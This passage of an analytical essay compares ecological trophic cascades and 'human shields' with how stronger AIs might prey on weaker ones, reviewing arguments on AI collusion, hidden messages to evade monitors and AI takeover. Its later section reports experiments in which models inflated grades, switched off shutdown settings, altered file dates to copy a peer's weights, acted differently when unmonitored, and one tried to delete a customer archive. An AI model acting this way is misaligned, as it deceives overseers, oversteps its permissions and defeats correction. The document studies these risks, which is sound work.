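Ellis and Faletti measured how much the grouper restrained the lionfish by comparing pits that had both with pits that had only a lionfish. In rounded figures, pits with both had about six times as many young fish. But the grouper also increased the number of young fish about two and a half times where there was no lionfish, perhaps by disturbing other predators. If the grouper and the lionfish had affected young fish independently, pits with both would have had about 41 young fish for every 100 in pits with neither, but they had about 100. That difference is a better estimate of the grouper's effect on the lionfish, though it is uncertain because there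 were only four pits per treatment.

The lionfish's stomach contents are more direct evidence. Lionfish living alone had eaten mostly fish, while those living with a grouper had eaten mostly crustaceans. The grouper therefore seems to have changed the lionfish's diet, which helped the young fish but may have harmed other prey. Two species of cleaner shrimp, which pick parasites off fish, declined by 14.7% in pits with lionfish and increased by 56.2% in pits without them.

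### Fear without a predator

Even in the Bahamas, the Nassau groupers could have killed some of the smaller groupers. In *Fear of large carnivores causes a trophic cascade*, Suraci, Clinchy and colleagues (2016) ruled out killing by using recordings. For a month, they played the calls of large carnivores to wild raccoons in a place where people had wiped out most of these predators. The raccoons foraged less, which benefited the animals they eat and in turn affected one of those animals' competitors and some of their prey.

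The raccoon experiment is strong evidence that fear alone can cause a cascade, but a month is too short to show whether the fear would last. Raccoons that heard the calls for a year without meeting a predator might well learn to ignore them. Swedish foxes seem to have adapted even to real wolves, since their numbers recovered after wolves had held a territory for two years.

Other mesopredators don't respond with fear. For *Wolf risk fails to inspire fear in two mesocarnivores suggesting facilitation prevails* (2022), Diserens, Churski and colleagues put out trays of food for raccoon dogs and red foxes in Poland's Białowieża Forest. Such experiments measure fear by the food left behind, because a frightened animal stops eating sooner. Raccoon dogs ate more where they were more likely to meet wolves. Where wolves were rare, adding wolf scent made the raccoon dogs eat more.

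The likely reason is that wolves leave carcasses, so their scent can mean food as well as danger. How much they leave depends on pack size. Wikenros and colleagues cite research showing that Scandinavian packs of two or three wolves kill more than they need, while packs of six to nine kill barely enough or too little. A small pack may therefore offer a fox more food and less danger than a large one. Wikenros and colleagues also say that their results for foxes and lynx contradict the idea that apex predators suppress mesopredators more by making them keep away than by killing them.

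Ellis and Faletti, by contrast, cite reviews which found that effects through changes in behaviour are often at least as strong as effects through changes in numbers. Those reviews cover many kinds of food chain, so both can be right. A top predator that leaves no scraps has nothing to attract smaller predators and offset their fear, which may be why the fish experiments gave such clear results.

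### People as the top predator

The analogy to AI treats people as the top predator, and they fit that role well in some respects. According to *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer*, a 2015 worldwide survey by Darimont and colleagues found that people kill prey at much higher rates than other predators do, and introduced the term "super predator" for them.

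Wild animals seem to fear people more than other predators. Liana Zanette, who worked on the raccoon experiment, and other researchers have compared animals' reactions to recordings of people talking and of other predators' calls. In and around South Africa's Kruger National Park, 95% of 19 species, including giraffes, leopards, hyenas and elephants, ran more often or fled faster from human voices than from lion calls. On average, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices. In experiments elsewhere that compared people with leopards, cougars, bears, dogs or wolves, the reaction to people was a median of 2.1 times as strong, with a range of 1.4 to 5.0.

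In some experiments, recorded human speech alone has also caused cascades, changing the behaviour of carnivores and thereby affecting the animals they hunt and plants. Fear of people can therefore restrain predators, as fear of wolves might. But a voice from a nearby loudspeaker suggests that a person is only metres away, so these experiments measure how animals respond to a close encounter. They provide less evidence about whether animals avoid the farms, roads and towns where people live.

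### The human shield

Some animals settle near people because their predators avoid people, an effect ecologists call the human shield. *Human visitation limits the utility of protected areas as ecological baselines* (2017) lists cases from at least six sites in North America, Europe and Africa. In 1910, before the effect had this name, the naturalist John Muir wrote that animals on Kenya's Athi Plains had learned that they were safer from both lions and men near the railroad.

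*Fear, human shields and the redistribution of prey and predators* (Berger 2007) is the best-known test of the idea. Brown bears, which can cause up to 90% of deaths among newborn moose, were returning to the area around Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming after a 60-year absence. From 1995 to 2004, Berger's team followed 18 to 25 marked female moose a year. Nine-tenths of the births fell within the same nine days, so Berger could compare where mothers gave birth with where females without calves were at the same time.

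Mothers in bear country gave birth an average of 122 metres closer to paved roads each year, moving more than a kilometre over the whole period. They moved closer as the bears returned, and the bears avoid land within about 500 metres of a road. Females without calves did not move closer, and neither did mothers in places without bears. This is strong evidence that the mothers were responding to danger to their calves, because a general attraction to roads should have drawn the other females too. Berger also ruled out road salt, because Wyoming does not use it.

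But Berger measured where calves were born and did not show that more of them survived near roads. Berger also warned that the effect might be temporary. In Alaska and the northern Rockies, where bears have always been present, bears don't avoid roads and moose don't tend to give birth near roads.

Steyaert, Leclerc and colleagues (2016), in *Human shields mediate sexual conflict in a top predator*, linked the survival of brown bear cubs in Sweden to the presence of people, whom adult males avoid. Males kill cubs that aren't theirs so that they can mate with the mothers. About 35% of cubs die each year, mostly in the mating season and mostly for this reason. Steyaert and colleagues used satellite collars to compare mothers that kept their cubs through the mating season with mothers that lost the whole litter.

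The successful mothers' median distance from the nearest house was 783 metres, compared with 1,213 metres for the unsuccessful ones. Random points in the two groups' home ranges were about equally far from houses, at 1,070 and 1,035 metres, so the successful mothers did not simply live in more built-up areas. They may still have been older or more skilled, which could explain both where they went and why their cubs survived. Because the danger came from stronger members of the same species, this case is the closest parallel in this literature to a weaker AI that relies on human oversight for protection from stronger AIs.

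Shelter near people has a drawback even when it works. Mothers with cubs had a poorer diet than other bears during the mating season, and moved away from people once the season ended. The shelter also depended on hunting rules. People kill many bears near settlements, but the hunting season doesn't open until late August, and the law protects mothers with cubs.

A human shield also depends on the predator's fear of people. According to *Breaking the human shield*, spotted hyenas in an African reserve avoided places where researchers played threatening human voices by day, and their prey moved into those places. Neither the hyenas nor their prey avoided places with tourists. The hyenas had apparently learned that tourists were harmless, so the tourists gave the prey no protection.

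Berger found a similar difference in moose calves. When the team sedated mothers with darts, the calves stayed beside them in 97% of cases inside the park, where hunting is illegal, but in only 25% outside it, where people hunt. If predators learn in the same way, a park where people stop hunting them may eventually stop protecting the animals that shelter there.

### Coyotes and bobcats in Washington

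Prugh, Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of large carnivores amplifies human-caused mortality for mesopredators*, studied smaller predators' use of areas near people as a refuge from large carnivores, in places where people also kill the smaller predators. They put tracking collars on 35 coyotes, 37 bobcats, 22 wolves and 60 cougars in two areas of northern Washington State, each about 5,000 square kilometres, with farms, logging, hunting and scattered houses. Wolves had begun returning to the state in 2008, while cougars had never left.

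Prugh and colleagues scored each place on an index of human influence, from −0.5 for wilderness to 0.5 for a city. They then compared the scores of the places coyotes and bobcats used most, with and without large carnivores in the area.

| | Coyotes | Bobcats |
|---|---|---|
| Most-used level of human influence, no wolves | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Most-used level, wolves present | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Most-used level, no cougars | −0.01 | −0.38 |
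| Most-used level, cougars present | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Collared animals that people killed | 14 | 11 |
| Collared animals that large carnivores killed | 5 | 3 |
| Yearly risk of death from people | 30% | 25% |
| Yearly risk of death from large carnivores | 10% | 7% |

Wolves and cougars avoided people. Where wolves or cougars lived, coyotes and bobcats moved toward people, and the places they preferred had on average about twice as much human influence as those they preferred elsewhere. But people killed at least three times as many coyotes and bobcats as large carnivores did. Of the 25 animals that people killed, hunters shot 16, trappers took eight and a vehicle hit one. Prugh and colleagues call this a "lethal human shield" and conclude that the return of large carnivores may suppress smaller ones more strongly outside protected areas than inside them.

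Prugh told The Wildlife Society that the animals' fear of large carnivores was "actually stronger than their fear of humans". This seems to contradict the Kruger result. Prugh and colleagues attribute the difference to animals responding more strongly to direct signs of people, such as voices, than to the scattered signs in farmland. A rifle kills from far away, and a trap kills when nobody is there, so neither gives an animal much warning. Coyotes may also judge wolves, which they evolved alongside, better than they judge modern hunters. Another possibility is that food from rubbish, livestock and crops makes up for some of the danger of living near people.

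Moving toward people may have lowered the coyotes' risk of death, even if people caused most of the deaths among those that moved. Suppose that a coyote in wolf country has a yearly risk of death of 35% from wolves and 5% from people, and that near people the risks are 10% and 25%. Moving toward people then lowers its total risk from about 40% to about 35%. Wolves killed none of the collared coyotes in Washington, perhaps because the coyotes avoided them so carefully. The risks in the table are averages, so testing whether the shield helped requires comparing coyotes that moved toward people with similar coyotes that stayed away.

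Still, people in Washington were much more dangerous to the sheltering animals than people were to Grand Teton's moose or Sweden's mother bears. In all three places, the stronger predator avoided people, so staying near people protected the animals from it. Whether staying near people was safe overall depended on how people treated the sheltering animals.

### Whether people can do an apex predator's work

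People kill many mesopredators, but the 2009 paper that gave mesopredator release its standard definition gives reasons to doubt that this killing can replace the wolves and big cats people have removed. The first is that mesopredators recover quickly, because they are numerous and breed fast. Federal agents in 17 American states killed predators, mostly coyotes, for 60 years as part of control efforts that cost $1.6 billion, with no apparent effect on trends in sheep production.

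When people in Florida removed raccoons to protect sea turtle eggs, ghost crabs ate more of the eggs because the raccoons had been holding the crabs back. Guarding against mesopredators without killing them also has drawbacks. In parts of Africa that have lost most of their lions and leopards, olive baboons raid crops so often that families take children out of school to help guard the fields.

The same ecologists gave fear as a second reason. They argued that an apex predator's effect on behaviour can be stronger than the effect of its killing, and that people would find the effect on behaviour exceptionally hard to reproduce. Their examples were the Bahamas groupers and the wolves reintroduced to Yellowstone National Park. In the Yellowstone account, elk that feared wolves stopped feeding along the streams, so the plants there grew back and beavers returned.

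The Yellowstone example is weaker than it seemed. American Scientist's *A Landscape of Fear of Humans* notes a competing explanation, that the rise in beavers caused the plants to recover. Beaver dams raise the water level, which helps willows grow. The wolves also killed many elk, so the plants may have recovered partly because fewer elk were eating them. The grouper experiment doesn't have these problems, and the argument about fear doesn't depend on Yellowstone.

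Later research has weakened the claim that people can't inspire the same fear that predators do. Recorded human voices frighten many species more than the calls of their natural predators do, and playing them doesn't require killing any animals. But the hyenas that ignored tourists suggest that the fear fades if people stop being dangerous, and a loudspeaker covers a much smaller area than a wolf pack.

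In Washington, coyotes avoided people less than they avoided wolves, although people killed 14 of the collared coyotes and wolves killed none. Killing at that rate may still reduce coyote numbers, but Prugh and colleagues note that coyotes make up for heavy losses by breeding more and moving in from elsewhere. The killing may therefore do little more than replace one generation with the next, and the survivors may not learn to avoid the places where people hunt them. Prugh and colleagues also note that some other species may not be able to make up for such losses. Being killed by both people and returning large carnivores could make those species locally extinct.

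## Arguments about whether stronger AIs would prey on weaker ones

The third premise of the AI argument is that strong AIs acting freely would harm weaker ones. They would need a motive other than hunger, since AIs run on chips and electricity and don't feed on each other. Several writers have proposed such a motive, mostly while arguing about whether AIs would harm people.

### What a strong AI could gain

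Computing power is the closest thing AIs have to food. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips runs 1,000 copies of a weaker AI. A stronger AI that needs 100 chips per copy could run 100 more copies of itself by taking over the data centre. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines a cruder case. An AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the steel collector begins dismantling its creator's hardware. When the creator tries to disable the steel collector, the steel collector destroys it.

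A stronger AI might also want to control a weaker one for its access. The weaker AI may have passwords, control of a bank account, or permission to change a company's software. The stronger AI could then use all of these, and the records would show only the weaker AI's name.

A strong AI might disable a weaker one to keep it from becoming a rival, since a developer can retrain the weaker AI or give it more chips. It might also do so because the weaker AI could report it to people.

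A stronger AI could also alter a weaker AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make it work for new goals. This is more like parasitism than predation. The lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and become the fluke's next host. But an AI that can copy itself has little need to convert another one, unless the other already has useful hardware or access.

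In some cases there is nothing to gain. The weaker AI may run on chips that are no use to the stronger one, hold no valuable access, and have no prospect of becoming a rival. Even when there is something to take, leaving the weaker AI alone may pay better. In simple terms, predation pays if

$$G - C > T$$

Here $G$ is the value of what the stronger AI would take, $C$ is the cost of taking it, including the risk of punishment, and $T$ is what it would gain from leaving the weaker AI alone and perhaps trading with it. If the 100 extra copies are worth 100 units and trade is worth 30, the stronger AI does better by attacking if $C$ is below 70. Human oversight discourages attacks by raising $C$. Ending oversight lowers $C$, but not necessarily to zero, because other AIs might also punish an attack. Most of the disagreement below is about $C$ and $T$.

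### The case for predation

Salib starts from three premises that people often use to argue that advanced AI is dangerous to humans. An AI can combine any level of ability with any goal. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and to acquire power and resources. And it is hard to give an AI the goals one intends. None of these premises depends on the weaker party being human, so Salib concludes that highly capable AIs threaten less capable ones for the same reasons that they threaten people. (Salib means words like "fear" metaphorically, and claims only that capable, goal-seeking AIs will act as if they had such states.)

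Giving both AIs the same goal doesn't always prevent conflict. If the paper-clip AI builds a better version of itself, and each gets credit only for the clips it makes, the two compete for the same steel, and the new version does best by eliminating the old one. If both want more clips regardless of which AI makes them, they no longer have that reason for conflict.

Salib infers that AIs of roughly human ability would recognise this danger before they could prevent it, and would therefore prefer not to improve themselves. Progress would then level off for a while, "at least if AIs have their way". Progress hasn't levelled off so far, but this is only weak evidence against the argument, because people still decide whether to build the next model.

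Vojta Kovařík (2026), in a LessWrong post addressed partly to AIs, argues more directly against expecting solidarity among AIs. Kovařík considers it a failure of imagination to think in terms of a human team and an AI team. People don't treat all other people well, and most of what leads people to exploit one another could also arise among AIs. The gap in power between a superintelligent AI and a simple AI doing chores for it could be much larger than any gap between humans.

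This is a good reason not to assume that AIs will be kind to one another, but it doesn't show that they will attack. When one AI is much more powerful than another, it would lose less by attacking, and the weaker AI probably has less to offer in trade. But the weaker AI is also less of a threat and may have little worth taking.

In Kovařík's example, a stronger AI seems more likely to exploit weaker ones than to kill them. A superintelligent AI probably wouldn't use copies of itself for simple work, because simpler AIs would need fewer resources, so it would have a reason to keep them running. Kovařík's worst case is that the most efficient way of producing mental work involves suffering, as in factory farming, and that the AIs in charge don't care. Kovařík doesn't know how likely this is. It would be a harm only if the simpler AIs can suffer, which is also unknown.

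Kovařík also gives a reason to doubt Salib's second premise. Reasoning about acquiring power and resources suits agents that try to maximise stable, well-defined goals. Many AIs aren't like that, and Kovařík expects many to end up caring to some extent about honesty, cooperation and the well-being of conscious beings, as an imperfect result of their training. If so, Salib's argument applies to only some strong AIs. Kovařík concedes that the post serves human interests, since it advises AIs to cooperate with people.

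Another argument that stronger AIs would prey on weaker ones is based on natural selection and doesn't depend on what any particular AI wants. Natural selection needs only variation among individuals, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast the variants spread. AIs meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy the successful ones more. An AI that resists shutdown and acquires more hardware would spread faster than one that doesn't, so such AIs could become common even if nobody designed them to be selfish. This could harm AIs as well as people, because AIs could get stuck in arms races that use up resources and leave none of them better off.

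Selection can also favour cooperation, so the argument needs to explain why it wouldn't protect weaker AIs. One way cooperation evolves is through kinship. Biologists summarise this with Hamilton's rule, under which a tendency to help spreads if

$$rb > c$$

where $r$ is how closely the helper and the recipient are related, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, and $c$ is the cost to the helper. Suppose helping costs a strong AI 10 copies of itself and lets a weaker AI make 30 more. If the two are identical ($r = 1$), the benefit counts as 30 and helping spreads. If $r$ is 0.1, the benefit counts as 3 and it doesn't. An unrelated weak AI would get little protection this way. For two models of different sizes from the same developer, it isn't clear how to measure relatedness at all.

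Cooperation can also evolve through exchange of favours, but only while each side has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example. Some who make the selection argument expect AIs to cooperate with each other but not with people, because people would have nothing to offer them. By the same reasoning, AIs would also leave out weak AIs that had nothing to offer.

For now, though, companies and their customers decide which AIs spread, which is closer to breeding dogs than to natural selection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what could happen as this changes. It takes up the nineteenth-century writer Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines might treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. In the model, AIs sometimes fail, and people are more likely to restore the aligned ones, so being aligned works as a kind of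 insurance. This insurance becomes less valuable as AIs learn to restore themselves, or as their numbers grow and human help is spread more thinly.

The model covers people and AIs, but similar reasoning could apply to strong and weak AIs. Strong AIs would have a reason to treat weaker ones well if they needed them for repairs or restarts and could not easily replace them. The model also suggests that people may favour AIs that only appear to comply if they punish misaligned AIs very heavily but can't evaluate them well. Such AIs could behave well toward weaker AIs until the oversight ended.

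### Alliances among strong AIs

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis (2023) argues against a proposal to control several powerful AIs by playing them off against each other. Ruthenis thinks this would fail because the AIs would find it easier to make deals with one another than with people, even if they had no goals in common. At first sight, this is a reason for AIs not to prey on one another.

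Ruthenis describes several ways AIs could cooperate with one another. Very good reasoners might think so similarly that each could predict what the others would do, and so cooperate without communicating. They could hide messages in ordinary text, where people wouldn't notice them. Or they could jointly build a successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own and hand everything over to it. People couldn't safely join that agreement, because they couldn't check the successor's goals.

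None of these is essential to the argument, which Ruthenis illustrates with a story about two colonial powers that a member of a local tribe tries to play off against each other. The two powers hate each other much more than they hate the tribe, but they share a history and meet far more often. Each learns of the tribe's offers, uses them as leverage with the other, and ends up with a better deal than the tribe could propose. The tribe loses because it "can't get to the negotiation table".

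Ruthenis assumes that the AIs are roughly equal in ability and discusses whether they would divide the world among themselves peacefully. Ruthenis doesn't directly discuss weaker AIs, but the argument seems to exclude many of them from the division. A weak AI couldn't predict the strong ones by reasoning as they do, might miss their hidden messages, and couldn't check the design of a joint successor. Ruthenis also says that the strong AIs would have no interest in adding members, since they would have to give each new member a share.

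Weak AIs could still get something. Suppose three strong AIs control 100 units of resources between them and a weaker AI controls 4. In an equal four-way split, each strong AI would lose about 7 units on average, so they would refuse. But if each AI's share matched what it brought, the strong AIs would lose nothing by admitting the weaker one. They would exclude it only if taking its 4 units would use up resources worth less than those units, which is the same condition as for any other predation.

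A weak AI might also be easier to make deals with than a person, because strong AIs may be able to inspect its weights, predict what it will do, and so trust it. But it couldn't inspect them in return, so it would have to rely on their promises. That is better than being unable to negotiate at all, but perhaps not by much in practice.

One commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that partly aligned AIs would naturally side with people, and that the fully misaligned ones would then form an opposing coalition of convenience, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The commenter added that the Axis powers would probably have fought one another if they had won. If this is right, weaker AIs might find protectors among the partly aligned ones, but they could also be caught in a war between the two sides.

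The same discussion turned to whether the colonial story is accurate history. One commenter pointed out that colonial powers fought each other constantly and that local peoples took sides. Asked how often this left the colonised better off, the commenter replied that outcomes varied, and that the Cherokee had fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, partly because of whom they allied with. This shows that a weak party can gain something from rivalry among strong ones, but the Cherokee could fare much better than the Pequot, whom English colonists and their allies nearly destroyed in 1637, and still fare badly.

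A third objection was that an AI can be run like other software services, which typically read a request, answer it and keep no memory of it. An AI run this way wouldn't know who had sent a request or whether anyone was watching, and would have no spare time to plot. It would be just as unable to plan an attack on a weaker AI. The objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, because companies run AIs as agents that work for long periods and exchange messages.

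*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AIs would collude at people's expense whenever that served their goals better, but that human-controlled superintelligent AIs might also exist alongside rogue ones. Even then, friendly AIs couldn't guarantee protection, because an attacker can choose a method that is hard to defend against. If a rogue AI released an engineered virus, for example, developing and distributing a vaccine would take months or years even with friendly AIs helping. Weaker AIs relying on a strong ally could face the same problem if it is easier to corrupt or disable an AI than to protect one.

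Weak AIs could also protect one another. Salib argues that AIs may be better than people at acting together for a common benefit. Whether this works depends on how unequal the AIs are. If strengths add up, eight AIs with a strength of 10 each can hold off one with a strength of 50, but not one with a strength of 100.

### The fear of being next

Strong AIs might also leave weaker ones alone out of self-interest. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026), which is mainly concerned with protecting people, argues that AIs with property of their own would have reason not to seize anyone else's. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which is worth about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could change the law, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards,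 and the economy would collapse.

For a strong AI that owns $W$ and could take $g$ from a weaker one, the fear of being next is enough to prevent the theft if

$$pW > g$$

where $p$ is how much the theft raises the chance that others will later take everything the strong AI owns. If $W$ is 1,000 and $g$ is 5, a rise of more than half a percentage point is enough. Small owners therefore get some protection from having little to take. But $p$ must be above zero, which requires other AIs to see the theft as a threat to themselves.

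Assadi discusses three ways this could fail. A single AI might become so powerful that it had nobody to fear. AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating might respect only each other's property. Or AIs might respect the property of all AIs but not that of people. The second case would leave weak AIs as exposed as people, while the third would be good for weak AIs and bad for people.

Assadi thinks the second case is unlikely if AIs develop gradually and in many varieties, because it would be hard to agree on where to draw the line. Even a "treaty bot", an AI that two parties design together to enforce an agreement, could contain a flaw that the less sophisticated party lacked the skill to find. Organisations with very different skills also coexist now. Amazon is much better at coordinating than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but the seller's property is still safe.

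However, the state's courts and police protect the ice-cream seller. Assadi acknowledges that the worst seizures have happened when very unequal groups had no shared legal system, as when British colonists took Tasmania. Seizures can also persist within a legal system if the line between groups is clear. In the United States, slavery lasted for generations while white people's property was secure, and they had little reason to think they would be next. Benchmark scores or model generations might provide a similarly clear line between stronger and weaker AIs.

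However, stronger models soon overtake each generation of AIs, so every generation but the last has a reason to want a rule that protects the weak, as long as its members care what happens to them after they are overtaken. But they may not be able to enforce the rule on their successors.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) accepts that superintelligent AI will probably be misaligned, but argues that misalignment and a huge difference in strength are not enough to cause catastrophe. It starts with a case in which people can punish the AI, then weakens their position step by step. In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but has to compete with rivals for what people produce. In the third, it has no rivals, and in the last, it also has no long-term stake in people's future.

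The same cases could apply to weaker AIs. If strong AIs compete for weaker AIs' work, a weak AI that can move could leave a strong one that treats it badly. If there is only one strong AI, it still has a reason not to destroy something that produces value every year. Suppose it could seize a weaker AI's hardware for a one-time gain of 30, or take 8 a year from its work indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the yearly gains are worth 8/0.05, or 160. The weaker AI survives, but the stronger one takes most of what it produces. A stronger AI that didn't expect to exist next year, or didn't care about later gains, would seize the hardware instead.

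### Mutual benefit, indifference and merger

Predation is only one of several ways the relationship could go.

| Outcome | When a stronger AI would prefer it | What happens to the weaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predation | Taking is cheap and the weaker AI is easy to replace | It loses resources, function or goals |
| Exploitation | The weaker AI's work is worth more than its hardware | It keeps running on terms it didn't choose |
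| Trade | Taking costs more than buying | It keeps its goals and gets something in return |
| Indifference | There is nothing worth taking | It is safe unless it is in the way |
| Merger | A joint successor is cheaper than a conflict | Its goals survive with a small weight |
| Shared goals | Both want the same outcome | The stronger AI helps it or replaces it |

The hopeful argument from animals is that trade and indifference are common in nature. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys. Mutual benefit doesn't require equal strength. People could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. People also mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy others, but also easier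 to avoid them or cooperate with them, so it doesn't by itself make destruction more likely.

That last step is sound, but counting relationships in nature is a poor way to estimate the risk. People ignore plankton because the two rarely compete, while AIs in the same data centre use the same chips and power. Weaker AIs may be more like rainforest animals, which lose their habitat to people who have nothing against them.

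Bees are also hard to replace, but a strong AI that needs simple work done might be able to train its own small AIs with goals that suit it and stop using the others. Trade protects a weak AI only while replacing it costs more than paying it. Assadi cites Katja Grace's argument that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes, and that people don't trade with them mainly because they can't talk to them. AIs could talk to each other, but people who could build perfectly obedient ants would still have no need to hire wild ones.

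Merger is harder to classify as a harm. If a weak AI cares only about what happens in the world, it may do better by merging into a successor that gives its goals a 4% weight than by staying separate. If it cares about its own survival, merging may harm it because it may cease to exist. A similar complication arises when AIs share goals. A strong copy that wants the same result as a weaker one might shut it down to use its chips better, and the weaker copy wouldn't object if it cared only about the result.

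### Why a weak AI might side with people

People may be better partners for a weak AI that can't count on stronger ones. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues this about misaligned AIs that act strategically but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect more capable models to replace it. After that, its goals will influence the future only if a later AI gains power and is willing to serve them.

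Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely. Misaligned AIs probably won't share goals by chance, especially if each cares mainly about itself or if developers change the training data between models. A later AI might reward an earlier one for helping it, but the two can't agree on terms because the later one doesn't exist yet. The earlier AI could secretly try to give the later one its goals, but its own developers failed to give it the goals they intended, and it would have less feedback than they did. One commenter objected to part of this argument, saying that an AI might expect misaligned AIs to reach similar values after reflecting on them.

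People already exist and can offer AIs a deal now. In Redwood Research's central example, a developer donates to a foundation whose trustees look after the AI's interests. In return, the AI reveals that it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research, and reports security flaws and any secret signals AIs use to collude. People might later use better tools to check whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

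A deal with people can be better than acting alone, even for an AI that wants as much as possible. Suppose the AI has a 0.5% chance of getting all future resources by acting alone, and that its help would raise the chance that people stay in control from 60% to 80%. People promise it 5% of future resources if they stay in control, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will keep the promise. Its expected share if it helps is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2%, four times what it would expect from acting alone. People's expected share rises from 60% to at least 76%, even after giving the AI its share.

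The main weakness is trust. Redwood Research worries that people may not be able to make believable promises, since an AI can't sue and people have broken many promises. An AI that admits to being misaligned also gives away information it can't take back. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Goldstein and Salib, argues that under current law people and AIs each do best by disempowering the other, whatever the other does. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, so that the two sides could build trust through many small deals. These rights could also help weaker AIs if courts enforced them against stronger ones, but human courts would be hard to rely on once people had lost control.

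Redwood Research's case supports the AI argument's conclusion that weaker AIs have a reason to want human oversight to continue, without assuming that stronger AIs would prey on them. A deal with people becomes more attractive to an early AI even if a later one would only ignore its goals. But this applies only to AIs that people are willing to pay, and an AI whose goals are already close to what people want doesn't need a deal.

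Deals could also make predation more likely. A weak AI that can tell people about hidden messages or planned attacks is a threat to stronger AIs, which gives them a reason to disable it or win it over. Similarly, Ruthenis warns that if one AI watches others for hidden messages, the first message it finds might be a convincing argument for joining them.

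## Experiments and incidents involving several AI systems

The arguments about strong and weak AIs mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet. But companies already run AIs in groups, and researchers have tested whether models protect one another, share resources and exploit weak bargainers. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents began cooperating without permission, and investigators later read their messages. There is older evidence from much simpler programs, which have exploited one another since the 1990s without having goals.

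### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model worked for a fictional company on a task that would end in the shutdown of another AI, its "peer". Nobody told the model to protect the peer. It saw only a record of games the two had supposedly played, which gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

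| Task | Why the peer faces shutdown | What counts as protecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's finances | A year of losses earns the lowest grade | Giving a higher grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers | The average falls below the pass mark | Inflating the score |
| The same, with access to a settings file | The same | Switching off the shutdown setting |
| The same, with or without monitoring | The model must shut down a failing peer itself | Failing to do so more often when unmonitored |
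| Move recent files off a closing server | The peer's weights are an older file | Moving the weights anyway |
| Clear a closing server's disk | The peer's weights are on the disk | Copying the weights elsewhere first |

A model may grade generously for reasons other than protecting a peer, so Potter and colleagues subtracted the rate at which it did so when the company had no shutdown rule. A model that inflated scores in 60 of 100 runs with the rule and in 10 of 100 without it would have a rate of 50%. All eight models protected the peer in some way, at rates of up to 99%. They protected peers with good records more, but they also protected peers with bad ones.

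The same team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, includes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to move only files updated in 2025 or later. The model changed the date on the peer's file so that the file qualified, then moved it. In its final report, it openly gave the peer's high trust score as the reason.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the tests on five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most cases. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. More reasoning raised the rate for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it for GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The rates therefore depend on the settings and are a poor guide to any fixed trait of a model.

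The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. This is good evidence against the idea that AIs are loyal to their own kind, which coverage such as Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) could suggest. It also fits Kovařík's warning against thinking in terms of a human team and an AI team. The models may simply be reluctant to harm anyone they have a history with.

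In one of the six tasks, some runs told the model that the company would review its decisions and would retrain or replace evaluators that broke the rules, while others told it that nobody was monitoring. Some models protected the peer more when they were told that nobody was monitoring. This is a small release, but it is the reverse of a cascade because the less restrained AI shielded another AI from people.

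However, the models had nothing to gain by harming the peer, which did nothing and existed only as a spreadsheet or a file. The tests therefore show that some models will take risks for another AI when they have little to lose, but not what they would do if they could gain by taking its chips.

In the follow-up, the model had to clear a disk, and the remaining server had room for either the peer's weights or a human partner's files, such as research data or visa documents. The human and the peer had the same trust score. In some runs, the model avoided the choice by moving company files to make room for both. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete the company's archive of customer transactions.

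The replication tested five Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, and found that smaller models protected peers more, though the trend was uneven. If this held generally, stronger AIs might be less protective of others. But protecting a peer in these tests means breaking the company's rules, so larger models may only be better at following rules. Tests on one family of models aren't enough to settle this.

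### Sharing a limited resource

Several experiments test whether models will leave enough of a shared resource for one another. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a simple version in which ten players share a pool of 100 units. Each may take up to 10, and the players then split three times whatever remains. If player $i$ takes $x_i$, its payoff is

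$$u_i = x_i + \frac{3}{10}\Big(100 - \sum_j x_j\Big)$$

Each unit taken adds 1 to the taker's payoff and subtracts 0.3 from every player's payoff, including the taker's. If nobody takes anything, each player gets 30. If one player takes 10, it gets 37 and the others get 27. If all ten take 10, each gets only 10. So every player does better by taking more, whatever the others do, but when they all do this, they end up worse off than if nobody had taken anything.

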